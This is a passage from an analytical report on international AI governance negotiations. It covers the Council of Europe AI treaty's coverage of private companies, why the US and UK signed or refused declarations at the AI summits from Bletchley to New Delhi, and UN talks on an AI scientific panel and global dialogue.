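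American officials had pushed from the start for a treaty that covered only public bodies, with support from the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel, according to Euractiv's *From EU’s AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* (2023). At a committee session in Strasbourg shortly before the July draft, they proposed a softer version. The treaty would cover AI that a state designs, develops or uses, or that others design, develop or use on its behalf. Any state could declare that it would apply the treaty more widely, so private companies would be covered only if a state opted in. The EU came to favour an opt-out model, in which the treaty would cover companies unless a state exempted them.

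The opt-in and opt-out models can produce the same legal result, but only opting out embarrasses the government. Suppose a government does not want the treaty to apply to a company that sells private employers software for screening job applicants. Under the opt-in model it can do nothing, while under the opt-out model it has to announce that it is exempting its companies from a human rights treaty. The default also matters for undecided governments, because if they do nothing, their companies are covered only under the opt-out model.

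Hoxtell reports that European Commission officials wanted the treaty to signal that companies have responsibilities too. An opt-out treaty would also have been closer to the EU's AI Act, which regulates both public bodies and companies.

### The closed drafting group

By January 2023, the United States had asked for and obtained a drafting group open only to countries that might sign the treaty, Euractiv reported. The group was reportedly restricted because governments did not want their positions to become public, especially as the United States was trying to narrow the treaty. According to CAIDP, which cites Euractiv, the American delegation had also opposed publishing the zero draft.

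The committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, defended confidentiality on more general grounds. After leaks about delegations' positions, he told the committee in early 2023 that negotiators must be able to take a position without being quoted in public. Officials also argued that a smaller group would work faster, according to Hoxtell. The Commission initially favoured open drafting but gave way when some EU member states sided with the Americans and the British.

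Secrecy was not unusual for the Council of Europe. Stoyanova notes that in the 1960s its Committee of Ministers rejected a proposal to publish the preparatory papers of its treaties. When she asked in 2025 for the papers from the AI talks, the secretariat replied that neither the papers nor the states' positions were public. Outsiders therefore depend on leaks and interviews for much of what they know about the American position.

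Civil society groups objected strongly to being excluded from the drafting while the United States, which wasn't a member of the organisation, could take part. They had attended every meeting of the earlier expert committee for two years, according to Verfassungsblog. Their petition called the exclusion a breach of the Council of Europe's own standards on civil participation, according to Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence zero draft* relays a report that the committee had never formally decided on the change. Statewatch also published the zero draft with comments from several governments, one of the few direct records of what states wanted.

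The groups protested again in July 2023, in a letter described in ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023). Hoxtell also finds that closed drafting went against the committee's terms of reference, which called for meaningful participation by civil society. The 68 observers from civil society, academia and industry could still speak at full sessions and comment on drafts. But they had little time to do so, and confidentiality made it hard for them to consult their members.

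Even so, civil society groups had some influence. They helped secure Article 16, which requires countries to assess AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They failed to persuade negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally, which a coalition had requested in a letter published in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve outs*.

### The January 2024 deadlock

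The committee met from 23 to 26 January 2024, with a deadline in March, but the talks stalled over whether the treaty should apply to private companies. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if it did, according to Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The EU pushed for an opt-out, which Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* describes as an attempt to meet American concerns. The session ended without agreement, leaving the EU and the United States to settle most of the dispute between themselves.

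The threat is good evidence of a hardline position in favour of weaker rules, because the five countries made their signatures conditional on a specific term. It is weaker evidence of the American red line, since no one has published the delegation's instructions. The United States signed a treaty that does create a duty concerning private companies, which suggests that its red line was less strict than the threat implied.

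### What Article 3 requires for private companies

Article 3 treats companies that work on behalf of public authorities differently from other companies. Paragraph 1(a) requires a country to apply the whole treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. If a ministry hires a company to run an AI system that assesses benefit claims, the country must ensure that the company's work complies with the treaty.

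Paragraph 1(b) covers all other private actors, including the seller of job-screening software. A country must "address risks and impacts" from their AI activities in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It must also declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's main principles and obligations to these actors or by taking "other appropriate measures".

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) describes the duty in paragraph 1(b) as binding on every country that joins. To meet this duty, countries do not necessarily need new legislation and may use administrative or voluntary measures. They can amend their declarations at any time. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, so a country that relied entirely on voluntary pledges by companies could still face a challenge.

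The table compares Article 3 with the two models.

| | American opt-in proposal | Opt-out model | Article 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies acting for the state | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Other companies | Covered only if the state chooses | Covered unless the state exempts them | The state must address their risks, but chooses whether to apply the treaty's main obligations |
| When a state must make a declaration | Only to extend coverage | Only to exempt companies | Always |

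Hoxtell calls the result opt-in because each country can choose whether to apply the treaty's main obligations to ordinary companies. Stoyanova finds that the treaty still regulates these companies indirectly, since every country that joins must address the risks they create. She compares this with the European Convention on Human Rights, which can require governments to protect people from harm by private actors.

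Both descriptions are accurate, but "opt-in" alone omits what the Commission gained. Under the American proposal, a country that made no declaration would have had no obligations concerning ordinary companies. Article 3 adds a minimum duty and requires each country to explain its approach publicly. It is unclear how much this minimum duty requires, and Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish clearly between the two choices in paragraph 1(b).

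PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors. It welcomed the final draft but regretted that the treaty did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

Few countries have declared how they will apply the treaty to private actors. Like the EU, Norway said it would apply the treaty's main obligations to them, while Ukraine chose other appropriate measures, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database.

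### The limits of presidential power

The American negotiators would accept binding rules only for public uses of AI. Hoxtell's interviewees said the main reason was that Congress had passed no general law on AI. The Biden administration could act only under existing law, for example through executive orders. It could set rules for federal agencies and their contractors, but it had no general power to regulate how private companies developed and used AI. Its negotiators did not want to commit to broader rules before Congress had acted.

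The US negotiators' positions fit this explanation well. They agreed to duties that the president could already carry out and resisted duties that would probably need new legislation. They also wanted the treaty to cover national security, where a president has much more authority than over private companies. Even the minimum duty in Article 3 fits, because a president can encourage voluntary measures without Congress.

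The administration also does not seem to have opposed binding rules in principle. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of Congress, urged the American delegation to promote the administration's domestic priorities for AI. It quoted the administration's statement that voluntary commitments by companies were "only a first step" towards binding obligations. If the administration wanted such rules at home, it probably refused them in the treaty because of some constraint.

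However, much of the detail comes from one unnamed government participant, and negotiators often benefit from saying they aren't free to compromise. A Commission representative supported the general account, which makes it more credible because the Commission was on the other side of the dispute.

The president's limited powers do not explain why the Americans rejected an opt-out. By accepting the EU's offer, they could have exempted American companies without needing a new law. A better explanation is that they wanted to avoid embarrassment. Hoxtell concludes that the final text spared the United States from openly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty. Closed drafting similarly let American officials argue for a narrower treaty without defending that position in public. Officials may also have feared that lawmakers would see a treaty covering companies by default as an attempt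 to bypass Congress.

### Company lobbying

Hoxtell found that companies gave little input to the talks in Strasbourg. If they had dictated the American position, they would probably have lobbied harder. They wanted a narrow definition of AI and consistency with existing rules, but realised early that the treaty would affect them little. American companies expected no new regulation from it, and companies in the EU would have to follow the AI Act anyway.

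Companies' attendance fell considerably after July 2023, when the committee published a draft that no longer regulated them directly. Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had no representatives at the final session in March 2024, according to the Council of Europe's attendance list. IBM, the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica and the International Chamber of Commerce sent representatives.

Low attendance is weak evidence against lobbying, because American companies could lobby more usefully in Washington. On 24 January 2024, the second day of the deadlocked session, a letter to Secretary of State Antony Blinken strongly recommended against binding standards for private industry and warned against giving up regulatory authority to "an unelected European body". SIIA (2024), an American software industry association, published the letter.

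The letter came too late to have created the American position, which officials had held since the talks began, but it might have made a concession harder. Müller writes in *Battle in Strasbourg* that civil society groups suspected broader influence, and that AlgorithmWatch and ten other organisations had warned negotiators about company lobbying. Companies could also have influenced the talks indirectly if their lobbying helped to stop Congress from passing an AI law, since American negotiators cited the lack of one as a constraint.

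### The American, British, Canadian and Japanese delegations

Four governments took much the same position on companies, although their institutions and lead ministries differed. The table shows whom they sent in March 2024, based on the Council of Europe's attendance list. The list does not identify the heads of these delegations.

| Country | Ministry or office | Delegates |
|---|---|---|
| United States | State Department | Matthew O'Shaughnessy (human rights bureau), Elizabeth Amory (human rights lawyer) |
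| | Justice Department | Riane Harper, Philip Mirrer-Singer, Paul Zebb III, Kathryn McKenzie |
| | White House science office | Alex Engler |
| United Kingdom | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, including the Office for AI | Blake Bower, Mauricio Gibson, Eliza Riley-Smith |
| | Foreign Office | Elizabeth O'Connor |
| | No ministry given | Ten others, including Steven Malby, head of a human rights team |
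| Canada | Foreign ministry, including its Geneva mission | David Fairchild, Olivia Howard, Michael Zanette, Aaryn Zhou, David Romero Espitia, Anne Frenette |
| | Justice ministry | Michelle Mann, Lesia Stangret, Kendrick Lo, Cheryl Power |
| | Treasury Board | Omar Bitar, Benoit Deshaies, Amy Dunn |
| | Innovation ministry | Sharon Ho |
| Japan | Communications ministry | Tetsushi Hirano, Yasunari Ueno |
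| | Foreign ministry | Tomomi Kotoda, Hiroki Shimomura |
| | Economy ministry | Yusuke Iino, Takayuki Sako |
| | No ministry given | Ten others, including Yoichi Iida, an assistant vice-minister |

The makeup of the American team makes it hard to attribute the US position to the delegates' own departments. Six of the seven members came from the State and Justice Departments, both State Department delegates worked on human rights, and none came from the Commerce Department. One might expect such a team to want a broad human rights treaty, but other agencies could have influenced its instructions before it left Washington.

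The British position weakens the idea that difficulty in passing laws was the main cause. The government had a secure majority in early 2024 and could probably have passed any laws the treaty required, so its reluctance looks more like a policy choice. Hoxtell describes both the United Kingdom and the United States as favouring light regulation to protect economic growth and national security.

None of the four countries had a general AI law in force. Canada's government had proposed one in 2022 that would have covered private companies, but Parliament had not passed it. The EU, by contrast, was about to adopt the AI Act. Norway, which follows much of the EU's market law, later chose to apply the treaty to companies. Existing or expected domestic law therefore predicts these countries' positions better than the number of votes needed to ratify a treaty. But the United Kingdom, Canada and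 Japan may also have wanted to support the United States as an ally or protect their own AI industries. These explanations are hard to separate with so few cases and no published negotiating instructions.

### Why the others gave way

The United States got most of what it wanted because its signature was valuable. Many leading AI developers are American, and CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* reported that the treaty would have less power and reach without the United States, Canada and Japan. The value of its signature does not explain why the United States wanted companies left out of the treaty.

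The Council of Europe's secretariat tolerated the American proposal in the hope of attracting more countries, according to Euractiv. One anonymous source said the secretariat also hoped the United States would pay for outreach, as it did for the organisation's cybercrime treaty. This is plausible, but a single anonymous source can't establish that money affected the outcome.

Hoxtell reports that many EU governments also cared more about wide participation than an ambitious text. Because of the AI Act, a weaker treaty would do them little harm at home, but they wanted one that reached beyond Europe. The United States would lose little if the talks failed, and few possible agreements could win approval there (a small "win-set", in Putnam's terms), which made its threat believable.

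### The American signature after the change of government

The United States signed the treaty on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. President Trump took office the following January and rescinded the Biden executive order that had set AI rules for federal agencies. A government participant told Hoxtell that American ratification was highly unlikely under Trump. Even a president who supported the treaty might struggle to get two-thirds of the Senate to approve it.

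As of mid-May 2026, Verdragenbank still listed the American signature, but no ratification and no declaration on private companies. The United States is therefore not bound to apply the treaty, even to its own federal agencies.

The other governments weakened the treaty partly to win an American signature that may never lead to ratification. The treaty also gained signatures from the United Kingdom and Israel on the same day as the United States, and from Canada and Japan on 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. None of these four countries had ratified it by mid-May 2026. If a later American government ratifies the treaty, it will have to declare publicly how it intends to deal with private companies.

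## Delegations at the AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The Biden administration signed an international declaration on AI at Bletchley Park in England less than three months before it threatened to stay out of the Council of Europe treaty. Neither that declaration nor those of the later AI summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi created legal duties. Much the same governments met each time, so one can compare a country's behaviour before and after an election. Between the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and the Paris summit in February 2025, the governing party changed in both the United States and the United Kingdom, while their constitutions stayed the same. Both countries signed at Bletchley, refused in Paris, and signed again in New Delhi a year later.

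### Who went and who signed

The table shows who represented four countries at each summit and whether each country endorsed the main declaration. The Seoul summit produced two main texts, a declaration by a small group of leaders and a statement by ministers from more countries. The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed both, India endorsed only the ministers' statement, and China endorsed neither.

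| Summit | United States | United Kingdom | China | India | Safety institute staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Kamala Harris, vice-president. Signed | Rishi Sunak, prime minister and host. Signed | Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister, science ministry. Signed | Rajeev Chandrasekhar, junior minister, IT ministry. Signed | The US announced its institute there |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Head unconfirmed. Signed | Rishi Sunak, prime minister and co-host. Signed | Head unconfirmed. Did not sign | Head unconfirmed. Signed the ministers' statement | Unconfirmed |
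| Paris, February 2025 | JD Vance, vice-president. Refused | Peter Kyle, technology secretary. Refused | Zhang Guoqing, vice-premier. Signed | Narendra Modi, prime minister and co-chair. Signed | No Americans, others unconfirmed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office. Signed | Head unconfirmed. Signed | Chen Jiachang, vice-minister, science ministry. Signed | Narendra Modi, prime minister and host. Signed | Unconfirmed |

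The rank of a delegation's head is a poor guide to whether the country will sign. The United States sent its vice-president to Bletchley Park, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), and to Paris, but it signed at Bletchley and not at Paris. China sent a vice-premier, whose remarks PYMNTS reported, to Paris and a vice-minister to Bletchley and New Delhi, and it signed at all three.

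China sent a smaller delegation to New Delhi, which DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) treated as a sign of geopolitical rivalry. The delegation may have been smaller simply because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday, a possibility the think tank IAPS raises in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

The best evidence about safety institute staff in delegations comes from the Paris summit. Vance's delegation included Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan of the White House science office. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) cites unnamed sources who said the administration had cancelled trips by Commerce and Homeland Security officials, including staff of the US AI Safety Institute. China used the summit to launch its AI Safety and Development Association.

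Leaving the testers at home probably didn't cause the United States to refuse to sign the Paris statement. The disputed passages were about inclusion and international cooperation, on which people who test models have no special expertise. The White House made both decisions, so its general view of AI policy could explain each.

### What the host controls

The host government decides whom to invite to a summit, whereas every member of the Council of Europe had a seat in the treaty talks by right. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who led the Bletchley preparations for Sunak's government, planned for about 100 attendees. He wanted a rough balance of ministers, company heads, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). India registered more than 300,000 people for New Delhi, DGA Group reports.

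With so few places at Bletchley, the invitation to China caused a dispute in Sunak's own party. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, publicly asked him to withdraw it because she thought Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak replied that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. The way he split the summit partly met his critics' concerns. China joined the first day's discussions and signed the declaration, but on the second day Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, to discuss the more sensitive subject of testing models before release.

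The host also sets the agenda, and the summits' official names show how it changed, from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi. France chose five topics for Paris: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. India organised its summit around seven themes, most of them about spreading AI's benefits. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) describes each summit as a tussle between the host country's aims and those of the AI industry, in which the original focus on safety was diluted.

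Companies' promises also changed. In Seoul, AI developers pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold they had defined. In New Delhi, they promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. IAPS notes that the New Delhi declaration did not mention frontier AI.

Hosts influence a declaration most before the leaders arrive. Diplomats work on a draft for weeks and bracket the passages they can't agree on, and only a few brackets remain by the summit, according to Worldcrunch. France and India ran a governance working group for the Paris summit with 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society groups. Its co-chairs, Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry and Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry, described seven months of meetings in *Statement on International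 Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

Those dates matter for the American refusal because most of the seven months fell before Trump took office on 20 January 2025. European officials were already discussing drafts of the declaration on 14 January and had the final version on 4 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The new administration therefore had 15 days to change a text others had prepared while Biden was president.

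### The refusals in Paris

Reuters reported from Paris that the United States did not immediately explain why it had refused to sign the summit declaration. Accounts of its reasons come mostly from unnamed officials and from Vance's speech. An official from a country that signed told the Financial Times that the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off, according to Unique Tokens' copy of the report, *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. The Times reported, in an article republished by Storyfa, that the Americans had pushed to remove wording about "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI and about "international frameworks".

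Three days before the Paris summit, European governments received a version of the summit statement, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It already listed "reinforcing international cooperation to promote coordination in international governance" as a priority and reaffirmed participants' commitment to start a dialogue and a scientific panel on AI at the United Nations.

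The reported objections fit the new administration's domestic policies. Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, issued just before the Bletchley summit, and had ordered federal agencies to end their diversity and inclusion programmes. In Paris, Vance told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. If the unnamed officials are right, the American delegation insisted on weaker wording, asking for particular phrases to be removed and refusing to sign when they stayed.

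The British government did give reasons, but they are harder to match to the declaration's text. It said that it agreed with much of the declaration but that the document lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't do enough on "harder questions around national security". Ministers later repeated this explanation in almost the same words, Lord Vallance in a parliamentary answer two weeks later and Baroness Twycross in a letter that July. They never identified a sentence that Britain would have needed to change.

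The complaint about governance is understandable, because the declaration called for better coordination and a "mapping" of existing rules without explaining who should do what. On national security, however, a footnote limited the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", whose declarations Britain had signed. Britain's objection could still have concerned civil risks, such as criminals using AI for cyberattacks, which received much more attention at Bletchley than in Paris. A few days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (Fortune, 2025). This suggests that ministers did care about security, though it doesn't show that security decided their vote.

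Other British explanations differed. Someone close to the government called the wording "too restrictive", according to the Financial Times report. A government source complained to reporters about language that Britain could not amend, PYMNTS reported, although Vallance told Parliament that officials had worked "incredibly closely" with the French. The minister responsible for AI mentioned "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*). The text could have been too restrictive in some passages and too vague in others, but nobody identified the passages.

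Figueiredo and Hersey also reported speculation that Britain refused to sign mainly to stay close to the United States. The prime minister's office denied it: "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". Britain had an obvious motive to avoid annoying Trump, who was then imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium. But it did sign other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

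Despite both refusals, the declaration went ahead with 58 countries, the EU and the African Union, according to Figueiredo and Hersey. Refusing therefore had less serious consequences than it would in a negotiation where one country's absence might ruin the agreement.

### What was different in New Delhi

A year later, the same two governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, along with China, India, 86 other countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the text, which differs from the Paris statement on almost every point the Americans had reportedly objected to.

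| Subject | Paris statement | New Delhi declaration |
|---|---|---|
| "Inclusive" AI | In the title and four times in the text | Word absent |
| "Sustainable" AI | In the title and one of the main priorities | Word absent, but a passage on energy efficiency |
| International governance | Calls for more coordination and supports the United Nations plans | No mention of governance or the United Nations, but a reference to "national sovereignty" |
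| "Voluntary" | Once, about commitments at earlier summits | Ten times |
| Security | A short passage on trust and safety, with military uses excluded | A short passage on the security of AI systems |

American policy on global governance had not softened. Kratsios told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*. The United States could still sign because the declaration did not call for global governance. It also signed a separate declaration with India that promised the entrepreneur-friendly approach it preferred.

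DGA Group reports that negotiators softened the declaration under outside pressure and renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons", but it doesn't cite a source or identify who applied the pressure. The name must have changed fairly early, because it already appears in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February. That draft differs from the final declaration only in small corrections of grammar and style. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, delayed publication by a day to "maximise" the number of signatories, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026), so the last day's diplomacy was about gaining support for a text that was already settled.

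France and India faced the same trade-off. France kept the wording on inclusion and international cooperation and lost two important signatures, while India left it out and got both. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that American support showed the New Delhi agenda to be "AI-industry approved". The declaration did place few demands on companies, but American support does not show that they influenced it, because a text that places few demands on anyone will attract many signatures.

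Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi is harder to explain. Ministers said they refused in Paris because the text was unclear on global governance and weak on national security. Those reasons applied at least as strongly in New Delhi, where the declaration left out global governance and didn't cover military or intelligence matters. One defence is that the New Delhi text had no plans for global governance to be unclear about. Ministers may also have decided that a second refusal would lose them too much goodwill. Even so, Britain and the United States made the same choice at all four summits, which fits a British wish to stay close to Washington better than it fits the reasons ministers gave. The two governments may also have reached the same view separately because they have similar AI industries, and four summits are too few to tell which explanation is right.

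### Elections and constitutions

Political structure alone does not easily explain why the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. Both countries reversed their positions between 2023 and 2025, although the US Senate still needed a two-thirds vote to approve treaties and a British government with a secure majority could still control Parliament. The difficulty of ratification also cannot have forced Trump to refuse, since the declaration was non-binding.

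In Britain, the government changed but the same ministry stayed in charge, which comes close to the test that the US–China talks could not provide. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology led on AI under both the Conservatives and Labour. Labour also kept the same main adviser, asking Clifford, who had led the preparations for Bletchley, to write its plan for using AI to raise economic growth, according to Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*. Labour published the plan in January 2025, four weeks before the Paris summit. A change of ministry therefore cannot explain why Britain signed in 2023 and refused in 2025.

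Britain's change of governing party may not explain why it declined to sign the Paris statement, because the United States, its most important ally, had also changed presidents, and the French had written a very different text from the one at Bletchley. The clearest test would have been to offer the Paris statement to Sunak and Biden. Biden's government would probably have signed, since it had no objection in principle to inclusive language or international cooperation. Sunak's decision is harder to guess. He cared more than Macron about extreme risks and might have found the statement too weak.

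Whether a new government is on the left or the right is little help in predicting how a country's position will change. Before the Paris summit, the United States had moved to the right and Britain to the left, yet both refused to sign the summit declaration. Labour was still promising a law on AI when Twycross defended the refusal in July 2025, so its decision in Paris wasn't a rejection of regulation in general.

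Trump was still president and Labour was still in office when the United States and Britain signed in New Delhi in 2026, so a change of party can't explain their reversal since Paris. The United States most likely signed because the wording had changed. A government's politics affect which words it will accept, and the host's draft determines whether it has to refuse. Kratsios was still rejecting global governance outright in 2026, though anyone who counts refusals without reading the texts could easily conclude that the American position had softened. The objection did not extend to bilateral talks such as the dialogue with China that September.

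The summits are also a weak test of how much a country's institutions matter, because no legislature had to approve the declarations and no company had to change its behaviour. The Biden administration signed the declaration at Bletchley but resisted duties on private companies in the Council of Europe talks, where such duties would probably have needed new legislation. Institutions could therefore have a large effect on a country's position in treaty talks and almost none at a summit.

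Approval procedures can affect how quickly a country changes its position. For the Paris summit, the European Commission told member governments of its plans in November 2024, received permission to negotiate in December and took drafts back to national officials three times in January. Every member state then approved the final version on 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). A substantive late change would probably have required consulting all 27 governments again. The British government, by contrast, was still discussing whether to sign on the last day of the summit.

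This difference should matter more for treaties. An American president acting alone can keep the country out of a treaty, but a successor who wants to join needs the Senate's consent. An election can therefore lead the United States to refuse a binding agreement much more quickly than to join one.

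## United Nations talks on an AI panel and a global dialogue

The host of an AI summit chooses whom to invite, but all 193 members of the United Nations can take part in talks at its General Assembly. Most of them have no large AI developers, and many have few officials who know the subject. Natorski (2025) writes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important international work on AI governance. The others can still vote in the Assembly, so they need a way to reach a position.

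In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. In the compact, they agreed to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups. They left the details to later talks, including who would choose the scientists and what the Dialogue should produce.

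The president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain as co-facilitators of those talks, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*. Co-facilitators chair the meetings and write each draft. They can't impose a text, but they decide which proposals go into the next draft, so Costa Rica had more influence over the wording than the size of its AI industry would suggest.

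### How a small mission gets a position

Most negotiators in New York work at permanent missions, which are embassies to the United Nations. A large mission can assign one diplomat to AI, while a diplomat at a small mission may also cover trade, development and human rights. That diplomat takes instructions from a foreign ministry that may have only the telecoms ministry to consult.

The timetable in 2025 was demanding. The United Nations' official timeline, *Pacto Digital Global*, lists twelve meetings with member states between 17 January and 11 June. Eight of these were readings, at which delegations discuss a draft in detail. The co-facilitators published one draft on Thursday 15 May and began the next reading the following Tuesday, which gave diplomats two full working days to consult their capitals.

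Diplomats without detailed instructions can compare a draft with wording their country has already accepted. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese-led one on helping poorer countries develop AI capacity, both without a vote. The 2025 resolution cites both. A diplomat who recognises a phrase from either can usually accept it without much risk.

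The other way is to rely on a bloc. The Group of 77, the largest bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, has 134 members, more than two-thirds of the General Assembly. China usually joins its statements. Its members include India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which have far more AI expertise than most of the others.

### How the Group of 77 negotiates

A bloc mandate is the authority that a group of states gives to the member that speaks for it. Kenya represented the Group of 77 through eight months of talks on the AI resolution, according to the Group of 77 (2025). The Group's statement does not describe how its members approved each concession, but its usual practice is as follows:

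1. The chair, a post that passes to a different country each year, calls the members' missions together. For a specialised subject, another member may coordinate the work, as Kenya did on AI.
2. The missions explain what their capitals want. The coordinator drafts a common position, and the members normally approve it by consensus.
3. The coordinator presents this position in the talks and proposes wording. Individual members can still speak for themselves.
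4. If other countries offer a compromise, the coordinator takes it back to the members, who consult their capitals if necessary. To save time, the coordinator may circulate a text with a deadline and treat silence as consent.
5. When the talks end, the chair announces whether the Group accepts the result. Iraq, which held the chair in 2025, did this for the AI resolution.

This procedure makes concessions difficult. Suppose one member would accept treaties from 20 to 70 on the scale used earlier for Countries A and B, another from 30 to 60, and a third from 40 to 100. The only treaties all three would accept lie between 40 and 60, so the Group's win-set is smaller than any member's. By Schelling's reasoning, the smaller win-set should get the Group better terms but make the talks more likely to fail.

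In practice, the Group may be more flexible than this, because a member can block a concession only if somebody at its mission notices the problem and has instructions to object. When small missions stay silent, members with more specialists make the decision. Those members also gain influence because the coordinator presents their position on behalf of the whole Group.

Outsiders know much less about the Group of 77's mandate than about the EU's mandate for the Council of Europe treaty, which was published. The best public evidence of the Group's mandate is a speech made after the talks ended, when its members had an obvious reason to present the outcome as a success.

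### What changed between the drafts

The speech listed four priorities: strong provisions on capacity-building, a meaningful role in nominating the panel, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and the continuation of both bodies under strong intergovernmental control. On the same day, the European Union listed a scientifically independent panel and a Dialogue that included groups other than governments as its priorities, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Readers can use the drafts to check how far each bloc got what it wanted.

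The table compares three drafts with the text the Assembly adopted. All three drafts are titled *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (United Nations, 2025). The adopted text is *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025).

| | 4 June | 24 June | 17 July | Adopted, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | A reminder that the 2024 Compact was non-military | Outside the resolution | Outside the resolution and the work of both bodies | Same as 17 July |
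| Nominations by states | The Secretary-General must consider them | Same | No mention | The Secretary-General must consider them |
| Candidates' conflicts of interest | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required | Same | Same |
| Capacity-building | "Capacity gaps" as a topic | Details on AI access, computing and skills | Same | Same |
| Later text on AI governance | A chapter in the review of the Compact | A General Assembly resolution | A declaration | "Common understandings" |

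Countries that wanted to keep military AI out of the talks succeeded completely. The co-facilitators' first outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), did not exclude it. The United Nations draft of 24 June excluded it from the resolution but could still be read as allowing the panel to study it. The United Nations draft of 17 July limited the panel's activities as well, so the panel cannot assess autonomous weapons, even if its members consider them a serious risk. None of the drafts identifies the governments that asked for this, though several military powers would have had reason to.

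### Who would choose the scientists

The panel's independence depended partly on who appointed its members. Under the draft of 19 March, the Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts to oversee all the panel's work, and governments in the General Assembly would have elected 40 advisers to contribute to it, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025).

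In May, the co-facilitators proposed a single panel of 40, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). A separate committee would have appointed the panel. States would have elected ten members of this committee, and the Secretary-General would have appointed ten. By 4 June, the co-facilitators had replaced the committee with the arrangement the Assembly adopted, in which the Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the Assembly appoints them.

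Both blocs could claim some success. The Group of 77 wanted a part in nominations, and the adopted text restored the duty to consider states' candidates, which the July draft had dropped. The European Union wanted an independent panel, and disclosure of conflicts of interest became compulsory. Other delegations may have made the same requests, so these changes don't prove that either bloc's pressure worked. But the return of state nominations is fairly good evidence of pressure from the Group, because it matches one of the few demands the Group made publicly.

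The resolution also bars United Nations employees from the panel and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The nationality limit stops the United States and China, which have many of the best-qualified candidates, from filling the panel with their own experts.

The panel's tasks became more modest during the talks. In February, the co-facilitators suggested that it scan for future developments, give early warnings and start research on capacity gaps. The March draft, as quoted by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), called for "timely and adaptive outputs" to keep up with rapid advances. Under the final resolution, the panel analyses existing research and publishes one summary report a year, which must not prescribe policy. It can add shorter briefs on particular subjects when it thinks them necessary, so it could still respond to a sudden development.

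### Money and the Dialogue's outcome

The Group of 77 won more detailed language on capacity-building, but no funding for it. The resolution mentions access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills in developing countries, and it encourages United Nations agencies to provide tailored help within their existing mandates and resources.

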